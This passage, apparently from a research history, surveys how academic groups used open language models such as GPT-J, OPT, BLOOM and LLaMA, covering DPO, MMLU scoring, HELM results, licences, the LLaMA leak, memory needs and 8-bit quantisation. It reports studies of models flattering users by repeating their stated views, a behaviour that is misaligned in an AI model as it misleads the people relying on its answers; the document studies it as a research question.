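The comparison with PPO on Anthropic's data was less satisfactory. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model released by the trlX project, but found no prompt or setting that made it outperform the base Pythia model. As a stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Havrilla and colleagues reported much better results for PPO on the same dataset, though they used human judges and a different baseline. Still, a strong research group could not get a good result from a public PPO model, which helps to explain the appeal of a method that avoids PPO.

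#### Did DPO need LLaMA?

LLaMA had been out for three months when the DPO paper appeared, but Rafailov and colleagues did not use it in these experiments. Their summarisation work started from CarperAI's fine-tuned GPT-J, a product of the earlier attempt to reproduce RLHF. Almost everything else they used was also available by the end of 2022. GPT-4 was not, but human judges could have replaced it. Pythia was newer too, though GPT-Neo, released in 2021, came in nearly the same size. An academic group could probably have invented and tested DPO before LLaMA was released.

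One reply is that a method's spread matters more than its invention, and that DPO spread because stronger open models gave people a reason to use it. The DPO paper itself provides a good argument for this. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting the desired behaviour from the wide range a model has already learned. GPT-J could learn to write better summaries, but no set of comparisons would give it knowledge or reasoning it lacked. Someone who wanted a useful assistant therefore had much more to gain from applying DPO to a better base model. Rafailov and colleagues tested no models above 6 billion parameters and left much larger ones to later work.

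Direct preference optimization was also attractive for its simplicity, whatever the model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making preference training much less complex and more stable, which would help a student with GPT-2 as much as a company with a far larger model. The preference data also stayed in use longer than the models. In 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* still counted OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's conversations among the most popular tests of RLHF methods, alongside the newer AlpacaFarm benchmark (2023).

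The base models did change. TRL began with GPT-2 and film reviews, but now demonstrates DPO on a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. That model is smaller than GPT-2 large, so its users did not switch to get a larger model. Its training is far more modern and it already follows instructions, which suggests that the quality of the starting model mattered to DPO's later users even when they wanted a small one that needed little compute.

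## Which safety questions were the early models too weak or too untrained to answer?

To study why an assistant refuses some requests or flatters its users, a researcher needs a model that does these things. An open model from 2019 to 2022 could fall short in two ways. It could be too weak, lacking knowledge or skill that only better pretraining would supply. It could also be too untrained, with abilities it did not use when asked. A university could in principle fix the second problem with instruction tuning or RLHF.

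### How much did the early models know?

Researchers often compared models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from school history to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Testers usually start the prompt with five solved questions to show the model what to do.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
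| GPT-J | 6 billion | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| OPT | 30 billion | – | 26.1% |
| OPT | 66 billion | – | 36% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | – | 39.1% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | – | 35.1% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | – | 46.9% |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | – | 57.8% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | – | 63.4% |

Most of the five-example scores come from *LLaMA*, Meta's paper on the model (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). The scores for BLOOM and the larger OPT come from *BloombergGPT* (2023), which tested both for comparison with a finance model. Those two figures appear in OpenCodePapers' *multi task language understanding on mmlu*, a list of published results. The scores without examples are plain averages of the 57 subject results that Black and colleagues published.

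These scores are only roughly comparable. OPT gains ten points between 30 and 66 billion parameters, but differences in testing may explain as much of that gain as size does. OpenCodePapers lists GPT-3 at 39.7%, four points below Meta's figure. Inconsistent testing also affected comparisons of later models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized Google for comparing two models using different prompting methods, one of which considerably raised the score of Google's own model.

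#### Did the smallest LLaMA really gain so little?

The table puts LLaMA-7B only 1.5 points above GPT-NeoX-20B, which suggests that the smallest LLaMA knew hardly more than a model released a year earlier. But the two scores probably come from different marking methods. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* ran both models through three programs that all claimed to measure MMLU:

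- The original program, from the test's creators, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The highest one counts as the answer, even if the model would rather have written something else, such as "Zygote".
- Stanford's program requires the model to write the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's program, as it stood in January 2023, compares the probabilities of the four complete answers, including their text.

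| Model | Original program | Stanford's program | EleutherAI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |

Meta scored LLaMA with an adapted version of the original program, but the 33.6% it reported for GPT-NeoX-20B probably came from EleutherAI's program, whose result is much closer to that figure. With the original program, GPT-NeoX-20B scores barely above chance and LLaMA-7B leads it by almost nine points. The lead shrinks to less than one point when both are scored with EleutherAI's program.

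The two results are consistent if GPT-NeoX-20B had learned some of the answers but could not match them to letters. Falcon-7B, another open model from 2023, had the same problem, scoring 25.4% with the original program and 35.0% with EleutherAI's. So part of LLaMA-7B's lead came from handling the multiple-choice format better. LLaMA-7B may also have learned more facts. Given five examples, it correctly answered 56.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, while Black and colleagues had measured 34.7% for GPT-NeoX-20B, though the two set-ups were not identical.

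The larger LLaMA models were clearly ahead by any method. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most of the tests that Touvron and colleagues ran, with less than a tenth of the parameters. They had trained small models for much longer than usual so that the models would need less compute to run. LLaMA-7B was trained on a trillion tokens, about twice as many as GPT-NeoX-20B and more than five times as many as OPT. It appealed to people restricted to the 7-billion size because it had at least the knowledge of a 20-billion-parameter model.

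### What difference did weakness make?

The broadest comparison from 2022 was Stanford's HELM project. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) gave 30 models the same tasks and prompts. Ten were open, 17 had limited access, usually through an API, and three were closed to the public. On most of the core tasks, the best closed or limited-access models were more accurate than the open ones. In six of the nine question-answering tests, no open model made the top three. Still, Liang and colleagues thought OPT-175B, BLOOM and Tsinghua University's GLM had greatly reduced the gap within a year. GLM was the most accurate of all 30 models at judging film reviews (95.5%) and on a mixed set of classification tasks (85.8%).

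Size helped, but not on every task. Only models with at least 50 billion parameters won clearly more than half of their head-to-head comparisons, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were smaller than that. Yet GPT-J was among the best at predicting text in several varieties of English. It also reached at least 78% on the mixed classification tasks, where OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the most accurate model overall, scored 66.7%. Researchers with a narrow classification problem could therefore do well with GPT-J.

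Testing a weak model can also give researchers the wrong answer to a safety question. One of HELM's tests, BBQ, asks questions about people from different social groups. For some questions, the text does not contain the answer, so a model that picks a person is relying on something else, possibly a stereotype. The three most accurate models on BBQ were text-davinci-002 (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia (44.9%). On the questions that the text did not answer, these three leaned towards common social prejudices, and all the others leaned the opposite way. Anyone who had tested only OPT-175B or GPT-J might have concluded that language models were biased against the stereotype. T0++, an open model, would have been a better guide than OPT-175B, even though it had only 11 billion parameters.

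#### When the format hides the ability

OPT-175B shows how hard it can be to separate weakness from lack of training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 79.1% when Liang and colleagues presented each option separately and compared the probabilities, which made it one of the most accurate models. When they listed the options together, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing, even though its knowledge was the same.

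Examples in the prompt can reveal an ability that a plain question does not. GPT-J got 23.8% of two-digit additions right with no examples and 88.0% with five, while GPT-NeoX-20B went from 57.0% to 99.2%. But even with examples, GPT-J reached only 0.9% on five-digit addition and GPT-NeoX-20B only 3.3%. Both models were too weak for that task, at least without a method that let them work through the sum in steps.

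### What does instruction tuning change?

The main evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human demonstrations and RLHF. Hired labellers compared the models' responses to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's API. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

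The smaller InstructGPT model did what people asked, though it had not learned more about the world than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). When OpenAI told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction.

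LLaMA was a base model, and a similar request affected it less reliably. Touvron and colleagues preceded each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts with an instruction to complete the sentence politely, respectfully and without bias. With the instruction, the average toxicity score of LLaMA-7B's output fell from 0.106 to 0.081, but LLaMA-65B's rose from 0.128 to 0.141, so greater capability did not make the model better at obeying it.

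Instruction tuning also raises scores on ordinary tests, which makes it harder to tell weak models from untrained ones. A brief round of tuning raised LLaMA-65B's score on MMLU from 63.4% to 68.9%. Meta's OPT-30B scored 26.1%, close to chance, while its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML-Max, scored 43.2%. In HELM, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter tuned model ranked in the top three for accuracy, fairness, and robustness to changes such as typos, alongside a base model ten times its size. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning brought broad advantages. However, text-davinci-002, also instruction-tuned, got only 40.8% on one classification task where several other models reached 97.5%.

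### Why didn't researchers adopt the open instruction-tuned models?

Academics could get models that followed instructions before LLaMA came out. BigScience released T0 in October 2021 and BLOOMZ, a tuned version of BLOOM, in November 2022. Google released Flan-T5 in October 2022, and Meta announced OPT-IML that December. T0 and Flan-T5 were built on Google's T5.

Lack of knowledge does not explain why these models failed to become the usual subjects of alignment research. According to figures collected by Touvron and colleagues, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL scored 55.1% on MMLU, eight points more than LLaMA-13B and the same as a 62-billion-parameter Google base model. OpenCodePapers lists a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 at 40.5% when it wrote out its reasoning first, which is higher than LLaMA-7B's score.

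The content of their training is a better explanation. Developers made most of the training data by rewriting existing research datasets as instructions, for example by turning labelled film reviews into questions about whether each review is positive. Many of the correct responses were a word or a short phrase. To test whether this sort of data produces a good assistant, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the T0 collection and on FLAN, a similar collection from Google, and compared the results with InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Against a common baseline, people preferred InstructGPT's responses 73% of the time, the T0-trained model's 27% and the FLAN-trained model's 30%. Ouyang and colleagues noted that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

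OpenAI was testing its own product on its own customers' requests, which favoured InstructGPT. But the models compared all shared the same base model, so the training data and method must account for the difference. The result suggests that T0 and its successors would have been poorly suited to studying conversation, even if they did well on benchmarks. Training on short tasks with known answers also gave a model little chance to learn when to decline. T0++ was uneven even on simple tasks. In HELM, it scored only slightly above 50% at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, while GPT-J, with about half the parameters and no instruction tuning, did well.

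There were also practical reasons not to use instruction-tuned models. A model tuned on the field's standard datasets is awkward to test with them, which is why Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages. Researchers also had little time to adopt the later releases, since LLaMA came out four months after Flan-T5 and two months after OPT-IML. Some might have adopted them if LLaMA and the assistants built on it had arrived a year later.

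### What does each safety question require?

#### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal depends mainly on training. A base model only continues text, so its response to a request for bomb-making instructions does not show how an assistant refuses. Researchers could study whether GPT-J or OPT would produce harmful text, but to study trained refusals or how users get around them, they first had to train a model to refuse.

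From 2022, academics could try to train the open models to refuse harmful requests, because part of the conversation data that Anthropic published that year concerned such requests. It is less certain whether the models could recognise harm well enough. In HELM, OPT-175B scored 50.2% at deciding whether online comments were toxic, which is no better than chance, although Meta had reported good results for it on racist and sexist statements. BLOOM and Anthropic's model both reached about 61%, and the best score was 66.8%. The test was hard for every model, so OPT's low score does not show that it could not have learned to refuse.

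#### Flattering the user

A model flatters when it changes its answer to match what the user seems to believe. The simplest way to test for this is to ask it the same question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated an opinion. For factual questions, this works only if the model usually answers the neutral version correctly. If it was guessing, a changed answer may reflect ignorance rather than flattery. GPT-NeoX-20B was a poor subject for a test built on such questions because it scored 26% on MMLU, close to chance, when it had to choose a letter.

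Assistant training is less essential for studying sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's views. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave models a short description of a user, followed by a question on which that user probably had a view. Larger models repeated the user's view more often, and base models did so about as much as models trained with RLHF. Academics could have run this experiment on OPT or BLOOM at several sizes. They would have needed API access to study whether the trained models people used behaved differently.

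#### Criticising its own work

Self-critique needs both skill and training, because the model must find a mistake it has just made and describe it on request. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write criticisms of summaries, which helped people notice flaws they had missed. Larger models were better at criticising their own output on most tasks, even though their mistakes were harder to find. An outside group could have trained GPT-J in the same way, but a poor result could have meant either that the method did not work or that GPT-J was too small.

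#### Writing out its real reasons

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text may not reflect how it reached the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error and seeing whether the answer changes. But they learn little about useful reasoning from this test if the written reasoning does not help the model solve the problem.

Only two of the 30 models that Liang and colleagues tested scored above 16% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. An OpenAI model trained on computer code got 52.1%, and text-davinci-002 got 35.0%. On a separate test of reasoning in plain English, text-davinci-002 got 65.1% and OPT-175B, the next best of the models not specialised in code, got 29.4%.

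LLaMA's smallest versions did not solve this problem. In Meta's own tests on GSM8K, LLaMA-7B scored 11.0% and LLaMA-13B scored 17.8%. Only the 33-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions, at 35.6% and 50.9%, matched the models OpenAI's customers could already use. An academic who could pay for API access in 2022 was better placed to study written reasoning than one who could run only LLaMA-7B in 2023, unless the study required changing the model's weights or examining its internals.

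#### Helping people to supervise

Some alignment researchers hope that AI assistants will help people check work they could not judge alone. Testing this idea requires an assistant that knows things its user does not. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic ran one such test with MMLU questions in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who could talk to an unreliable assistant before answering did considerably better than they did alone, and better than the assistant alone.

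The early open models were least suited to this experiment. GPT-J had little expert knowledge and could not discuss it reliably. Flan-T5-XXL scored well enough on tests but had not been trained for conversation. LLaMA-13B and the larger LLaMA models had enough knowledge to be worth consulting, but they were base models that someone still had to turn into assistants.

### Relying on the labs for larger models

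Some questions could not be answered with any single model. To learn whether a fault will get worse in future systems, researchers need to test it on models of increasing size, including the largest available. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest, launched in 2022 with a fund of $250,000, to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Inverse Scaling*.

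In one winning task, the model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual last word. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with a specified word other than "fonder", larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder" anyway. The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, but no first or second prizes.

Outsiders could develop their entries on public models, but the organisers relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind for much of the final testing. Some of the models were private, so the entrants could not have run those tests themselves. People without their own large models could contribute this way, but only to a question the organisers had chosen and the companies had agreed to help with.

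Even the companies' first results did not settle how larger models would perform. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) at Google later ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a private model with 540 billion parameters. Performance on six of the tasks fell with size at first and then recovered in the largest model. It kept falling on only four. Researchers with nothing larger than OPT-175B could have identified the decline correctly and still made the wrong forecast about bigger models. The downward trend on TruthfulQA did not last either.

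This dependence continued after LLaMA arrived, particularly for research on models that act through other software. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could turn requests into commands for a house-hunting program. GPT-4 succeeded in 77 of 100 cases and LLaMA in none. On a weather service, GPT-4 succeeded 81% of the time and LLaMA 39%. LLaMA often chose the wrong command or filled in the wrong details.

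Much of this gap came from a lack of training. Xu and colleagues tuned open models on automatically generated examples, then gave them relevant demonstrations and instructions to write only commands. Preparing the material took a developer about a day for each tool. The open models then matched or beat GPT-4 on four of the eight tools tested, even though GPT-4 received the same demonstrations and instructions.

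## Did licences, access rules or hardware hold academics back?

Licences and access rules probably did little to hold academics back from using the early models, since some of the earliest had the freest terms. Hardware mattered more, because the largest OPT and BLOOM models did not fit on most university groups' computers. But GPT-J and LLaMA-7B need about the same amount of memory, so hardware cannot explain why anyone would study LLaMA-7B rather than GPT-J.

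### What did the licences allow?

| Model | Who could get it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | Anyone | Almost anything, including commercial use |
| OPT, up to 66 billion parameters | Anyone | Non-commercial use |
| OPT-175B | Researchers whom Meta approved | Non-commercial research |
| BLOOM | Anyone | Anything outside 13 restricted uses |
| LLaMA, all sizes | Researchers whom Meta approved, case by case | Non-commercial research |

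BLOOM had the most elaborate licence terms. Le Scao and colleagues wanted a compromise between unrestricted release and protection against harmful uses, so BigScience wrote its own Responsible AI License. The model card in *Stronger Together* (2023), dated 6 July 2022, names this licence. The licence is free and explicitly covers fine-tuning BLOOM and using its output to train other models. Its restrictions concern harmful applications, so they did not limit ordinary academic study.

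Meta offered both OPT-175B and LLaMA to academics, staff of government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. Zhang and colleagues hoped that releasing OPT-175B would help researchers measure the limitations of large models before companies deployed them widely. They also wanted to save the energy other groups would use to train a similar model. Meta had trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 processors. Meta restricted access to LLaMA to prevent misuse, according to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The two releases differed mainly in access to their smaller models. Anyone could download the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, but even LLaMA-7B required Meta's approval.

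Researchers could download GPT-J without asking permission in 2021, but in 2023 they had to apply for access to LLaMA and agree not to use it commercially. If academic research grew rapidly after LLaMA's release, it did so even though LLaMA's terms were stricter than GPT-J's.

Because OPT-175B required approval, Carlini and colleagues had to stop at the 66-billion-parameter version when they tested OPT's memorisation. However, BLOOM was just as large and required no application, so from July 2022 the approval rule restricted research on only OPT-175B itself.

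Most university research is not commercial, so non-commercial terms were less of a problem for academics than for people who wanted others to build on their work freely. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of models, lists two versions of the volunteer-built assistant OpenAssistant. The version built on LLaMA has a non-commercial licence, while the version built on EleutherAI's Pythia has a permissive licence.

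### Did the leak matter?

The rules for LLaMA soon became hard to enforce. On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, as *Runaway LLaMA* describes.

Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes one of these requests, which accused a GitHub user of copyright infringement or unauthorised use. The user's page went offline, and the head of Hugging Face warned people not to upload the weights. Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

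Meta did not tolerate people hosting copies, but it is less clear whether it objected to people running experiments with them, because the known takedown requests concern copies posted online.

The leak at most removed a disadvantage, by making LLaMA about as easy to obtain as GPT-J had been since 2021, though still not as free to use. University researchers needed the leak least, since they were among the people Meta meant to approve, and a paper that used leaked weights would have made a breach of Meta's terms public. The leak was more useful to hobbyists, students who doubted that Meta would approve them, and anyone who did not want to wait. Academics may have benefited indirectly from software that these people wrote.

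### How much memory do the models need?

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in the memory of its graphics cards. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so a model with 6 billion weights needs about 12 GB. The intermediate vectors take up some additional memory.

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, needs about eight times as much memory. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the training. BLOOM would therefore need about 2,800 GB. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar figure of almost 3 TB.

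| Model | Running at 16 bits | Running at 8 bits | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 24 GB |
| GPT-J | 12 GB | 6 GB | 96 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 14 GB | 7 GB | 112 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 208 GB |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 40 GB | 20 GB | 320 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 130 GB | 65 GB | 1,040 GB |
| OPT-66B | 132 GB | 66 GB | 1,056 GB |
| OPT-175B | 350 GB | 175 GB | 2,800 GB |
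| BLOOM | 352 GB | 176 GB | 2,816 GB |

GPT-J and LLaMA-7B needed similar hardware, so a group equipped for one was equipped for the other. Either could run on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful consumer card of the time with 24 GB of memory. Both were slightly too big for full fine-tuning on a single 80 GB A100, the largest version of the data-centre card that Meta had used. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues recommended two cards of the RTX 3090's kind, or one professional card, and warned that fine-tuning took far more. Running OPT-175B would have needed 15 RTX 3090s.

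LLaMA let researchers run a better model in the same amount of memory. LLaMA-65B is almost the same size as OPT-66B but scored much higher on MMLU. LLaMA-13B, which beat GPT-3 on most tests, needs less than a tenth of the memory of OPT-175B, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3. On the day of LLaMA's release, Willison (2023) highlighted the claim in Meta's paper that LLaMA-13B would help more people study language models because it could run on a single graphics card. Meta also said in its announcement that smaller models would help researchers without much infrastructure.

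More hardware would have only partly solved the problem in 2022, because no open base model was yet as good as the larger LLaMA models. Even groups that could afford to run BLOOM got a model that scored lower on MMLU than LLaMA-13B later did.

Biderman put more weight on computing power in her statement to the Senate forum. She said French and Chinese doctoral students were doing work their American peers "would not dream of", and that they credited their governments' spending on computers. BLOOM was trained on a French public supercomputer, using 384 A100s for about three and a half months. Biderman was asking for public money for research like her own organisation's, and much of her case concerned training new models. She also said hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's models, so a shortage of computing power had evidently not stopped people from using models of up to 20 billion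 parameters.

### Fitting the largest models onto smaller computers

#### Storing weights in one byte

Storing each weight in one byte instead of two halves the memory a model needs, but can make it less accurate. A simple method rescales a list of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds them all to whole numbers:

x₈ = round(127 × x / max|x|)

A single very large number makes the small ones in a list less accurate. In the list 1, −0.4, 0.2, the 0.2 becomes 25, which converts back to about 0.197. If the list also contains 20, the 0.2 becomes 1, which converts back to about 0.157.

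Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that transformers with about 6.7 billion parameters or more produced some unusually large values in every layer's vectors, up to about 20 times the size of the others. These values always fell in the same few positions, at most seven in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven random positions raised it by 0.1%.

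They solved this by using 16-bit numbers in the calculations for those few positions and 8-bit numbers for the other 99.9% of values. This cut BLOOM's memory use almost in half. When Borzunov and colleagues checked the effect on three standard tests, OPT-175B's average score fell from 75.3% to 74.9% and BLOOM's rose from 70.1% to 70.3%, so the method did almost no damage. BLOOM ran about 5% slower when generating one text at a time.

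Dettmers and colleagues listed the largest model that various computers could run. Colab is Google's online programming service.

| Computer | Total graphics memory | Largest model at 16 bits | Largest model at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company server, eight 80 GB A100s | 640 GB | OPT-175B or BLOOM | OPT-175B or BLOOM |
| Company server, eight 40 GB A100s | 320 GB | OPT-66B | OPT-175B or BLOOM |
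| University server, eight RTX 3090s | 192 GB | OPT-66B | OPT-175B or BLOOM |
| University desktop, four RTX 3090s | 96 GB | OPT-30B | OPT-66B |
| Paid Colab | 15 GB | GPT-J | OPT-13B |
| Free Colab | 12 GB | GPT-2 | T5 or T0, 11 billion parameters |

From August 2022, a university group with a good server could run the largest open models. It could not fine-tune them in full, because Dettmers and colleagues had developed their 8-bit method only for running models and described 8-bit training as very difficult.

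#### Sharing a model over the internet

Groups without a server like that could keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory and load them onto a graphics card layer by layer. By Borzunov and colleagues' calculation, BLOOM would then take at least 5.5 seconds to produce each token. They proposed Petals, a network in which volunteers each run part of the model:

1. Each volunteer's computer holds several consecutive layers. With 8 GB of graphics memory each, it takes 44 computers to hold BLOOM at 16 bits, or 22 at 8 bits.
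2. The user's computer turns the text into vectors and sends them through a chain of volunteers' computers that together hold all the layers.
3. The final vectors come back to the user's computer, which chooses the next token and starts again.

In a trial with 14 machines across Europe and North America, some of them in university labs, BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens a second. Users could also train a small set of extra weights on their own computers, using gradients that the volunteers' machines sent back. BLOOM's original weights stayed unchanged, so several people could train different sets of extra weights at once.

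Unlike most company APIs, Petals gave users the vectors passed between layers, so someone with an ordinary computer could have tried a logit lens or a truth probe on BLOOM. To edit a fact with ROME, which rewrites a weight matrix inside a layer, they would have had to host that layer themselves.

Petals was also slow for experiments that generate a lot of text. To measure OPT-175B's toxicity, Zhang and colleagues generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts, or 5 million tokens. Generating that much with BLOOM over the trial network, one text at a time, would take about 70 days. Eight 80 GB A100s generating 32 texts at once could do it in about 14 hours. Generating texts in parallel would have helped on Petals too, but a large study still needed dedicated hardware.

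Borzunov and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Whoever hosted the first layers could reconstruct the user's text, so users with sensitive data needed hosts they trusted or a private network. A faulty or malicious volunteer could return wrong results. The network also depended on enough people offering their graphics cards without reward.

### What did researchers use OPT and BLOOM for?

Much of the notable work with OPT and BLOOM in 2022 concerned efficiency or languages other than English. Dettmers and colleagues tested compression on OPT, and Borzunov and colleagues tested distributed computing with BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM on translation, writing code and summarising in nine languages. Other researchers adapted BLOOM to languages missing from its training data or estimated its carbon emissions.

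The smaller OPT models were valuable because Meta had trained a whole series, from 125 million parameters upwards, in much the same way. Dettmers and colleagues used the full range to show that an earlier 8-bit method worked on small models but left large ones performing no better than chance. Le Scao and colleagues compared OPT with BLOOM at several sizes on English-language tests. Both improved only slightly with size, and BLOOM roughly matched OPT despite its multilingual training.

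The safety work mostly measured harmful output, and Meta did some of it itself. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 and showed slightly more bias on a stereotype test (69.5 against 67.2). In the hardest category of a conversational safety test, it gave unsafe replies about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for BlenderBot 1, a smaller Meta model trained on selected dialogues. Outside Meta, Stanford's HELM project tested OPT-175B and BLOOM for bias and toxicity, and Carlini and colleagues studied what OPT had memorised.

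These examples are too few to show what share of OPT and BLOOM research was about safety, but they suggest that hardware was not the only reason for the lack of work on assistants. Zhang and colleagues reported that OPT-175B responded poorly to direct instructions and questions, and tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. Even a group with enough graphics cards to run the model would first have had to train it to follow instructions.

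Efficiency research and safety research also overlap. Dettmers and colleagues were trying to save memory, but they discovered something about how transformers work internally. This required white-box access to the models they studied, which included GPT-J and four versions of GPT-2 as well as Meta's models.

### Which research needs which kind of access?

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) provides the best evidence on what access safety researchers used. It classifies 66 papers by how the researchers accessed the models they studied. The table combines its counts with its account of the access each research area needs.

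| Research area | Access it depends on most | Researchers' own models | API only | Open models | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: making models more honest, helpful and less toxic | Fine-tuning; versions of different sizes | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation: measuring abilities and safety | Generating text; sometimes fine-tuning | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Reading and changing weights and activations | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
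| Robustness: resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs | Fine-tuning; gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Bucknall and Trager's sample included 18 papers by academics, of which ten used only open models and five used only an API. No alignment or interpretability paper in the sample relied on an API alone. They finished collecting papers on 7 April 2023, six weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, so most of the open models in these papers must have predated LLaMA. By then academics were already doing alignment and interpretability research, the two kinds that most need open weights.

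The sample favours the big labs, however. Bucknall and Trager started with papers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added papers that cited them. They probably missed some academic work on bias and privacy that had little to do with those organisations. The open models in their sample may also include some that are not large language models.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said that access to suitable models influenced which projects they took on. The lack of large models hindered interpretability research least because, as one researcher put it, none of its methods were mature enough to be "computationally doable for the largest models".

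People who studied what only the best models could do had a harder time. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of names that stand for other things, as when x stands for a word, but found that 20-billion-parameter open models performed poorly on the task. Another said that the best downloadable models might have been barely good enough for some projects on rented hardware, but were still well behind the companies' models. A third was studying how models respond to fine-tuning and could not do the project without a practical way to fine-tune one. The largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune.

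## What did LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna make possible?

At the start of 2023, academics had plenty of open models, but none answered requests well enough to substitute for ChatGPT. LLaMA and the first assistants built on it changed that in about five weeks. A university group could now make an assistant for a few hundred dollars, examine its internals and change its weights. Most of the methods in the studies that followed would also have run on GPT-J. LLaMA mainly gave those studies a better model, and how much this mattered varied a lot between studies.

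### More training for smaller models

In 2022, DeepMind researchers calculated how to get the best model from a fixed training budget. For a model with 10 billion parameters, they recommended about 200 billion tokens of text, or 20 per parameter. Touvron and colleagues objected that this leaves out the cost of running the model. A large model may be the cheapest to train to a given level of ability, but it costs more to run. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, the amount they used to train LLaMA-7B.

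LLaMA-7B was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter and LLaMA-65B on about 21, which is close to the ratio DeepMind recommended. OPT-175B had been trained on only about one. The smallest LLaMA models, which were the ones most universities could run, therefore exceeded DeepMind's ratio by the most.

Training LLaMA-7B took about 82,000 A100 GPU-hours, a tenth of what OPT-175B had needed. That would have cost about $330,000 at $4 an hour, roughly what Stanford's team later paid for A100s. Meta had already paid for this training, so universities only had to pay for the much cheaper step of turning the base model into an assistant.

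### How Stanford made Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote in their announcement of *Alpaca* that research on instruction-following models had been difficult in universities because there was "no easily accessible model that comes close in capabilities to closed-source models". Their example was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

They saw two obstacles for a group with an academic budget: it needed a strong base model and good examples of instructions and responses. LLaMA removed the first. For the second they adapted self-instruct, a method that other researchers had published in December 2022, in which an existing model writes the examples:

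1. They started with 175 instructions and responses written by people.
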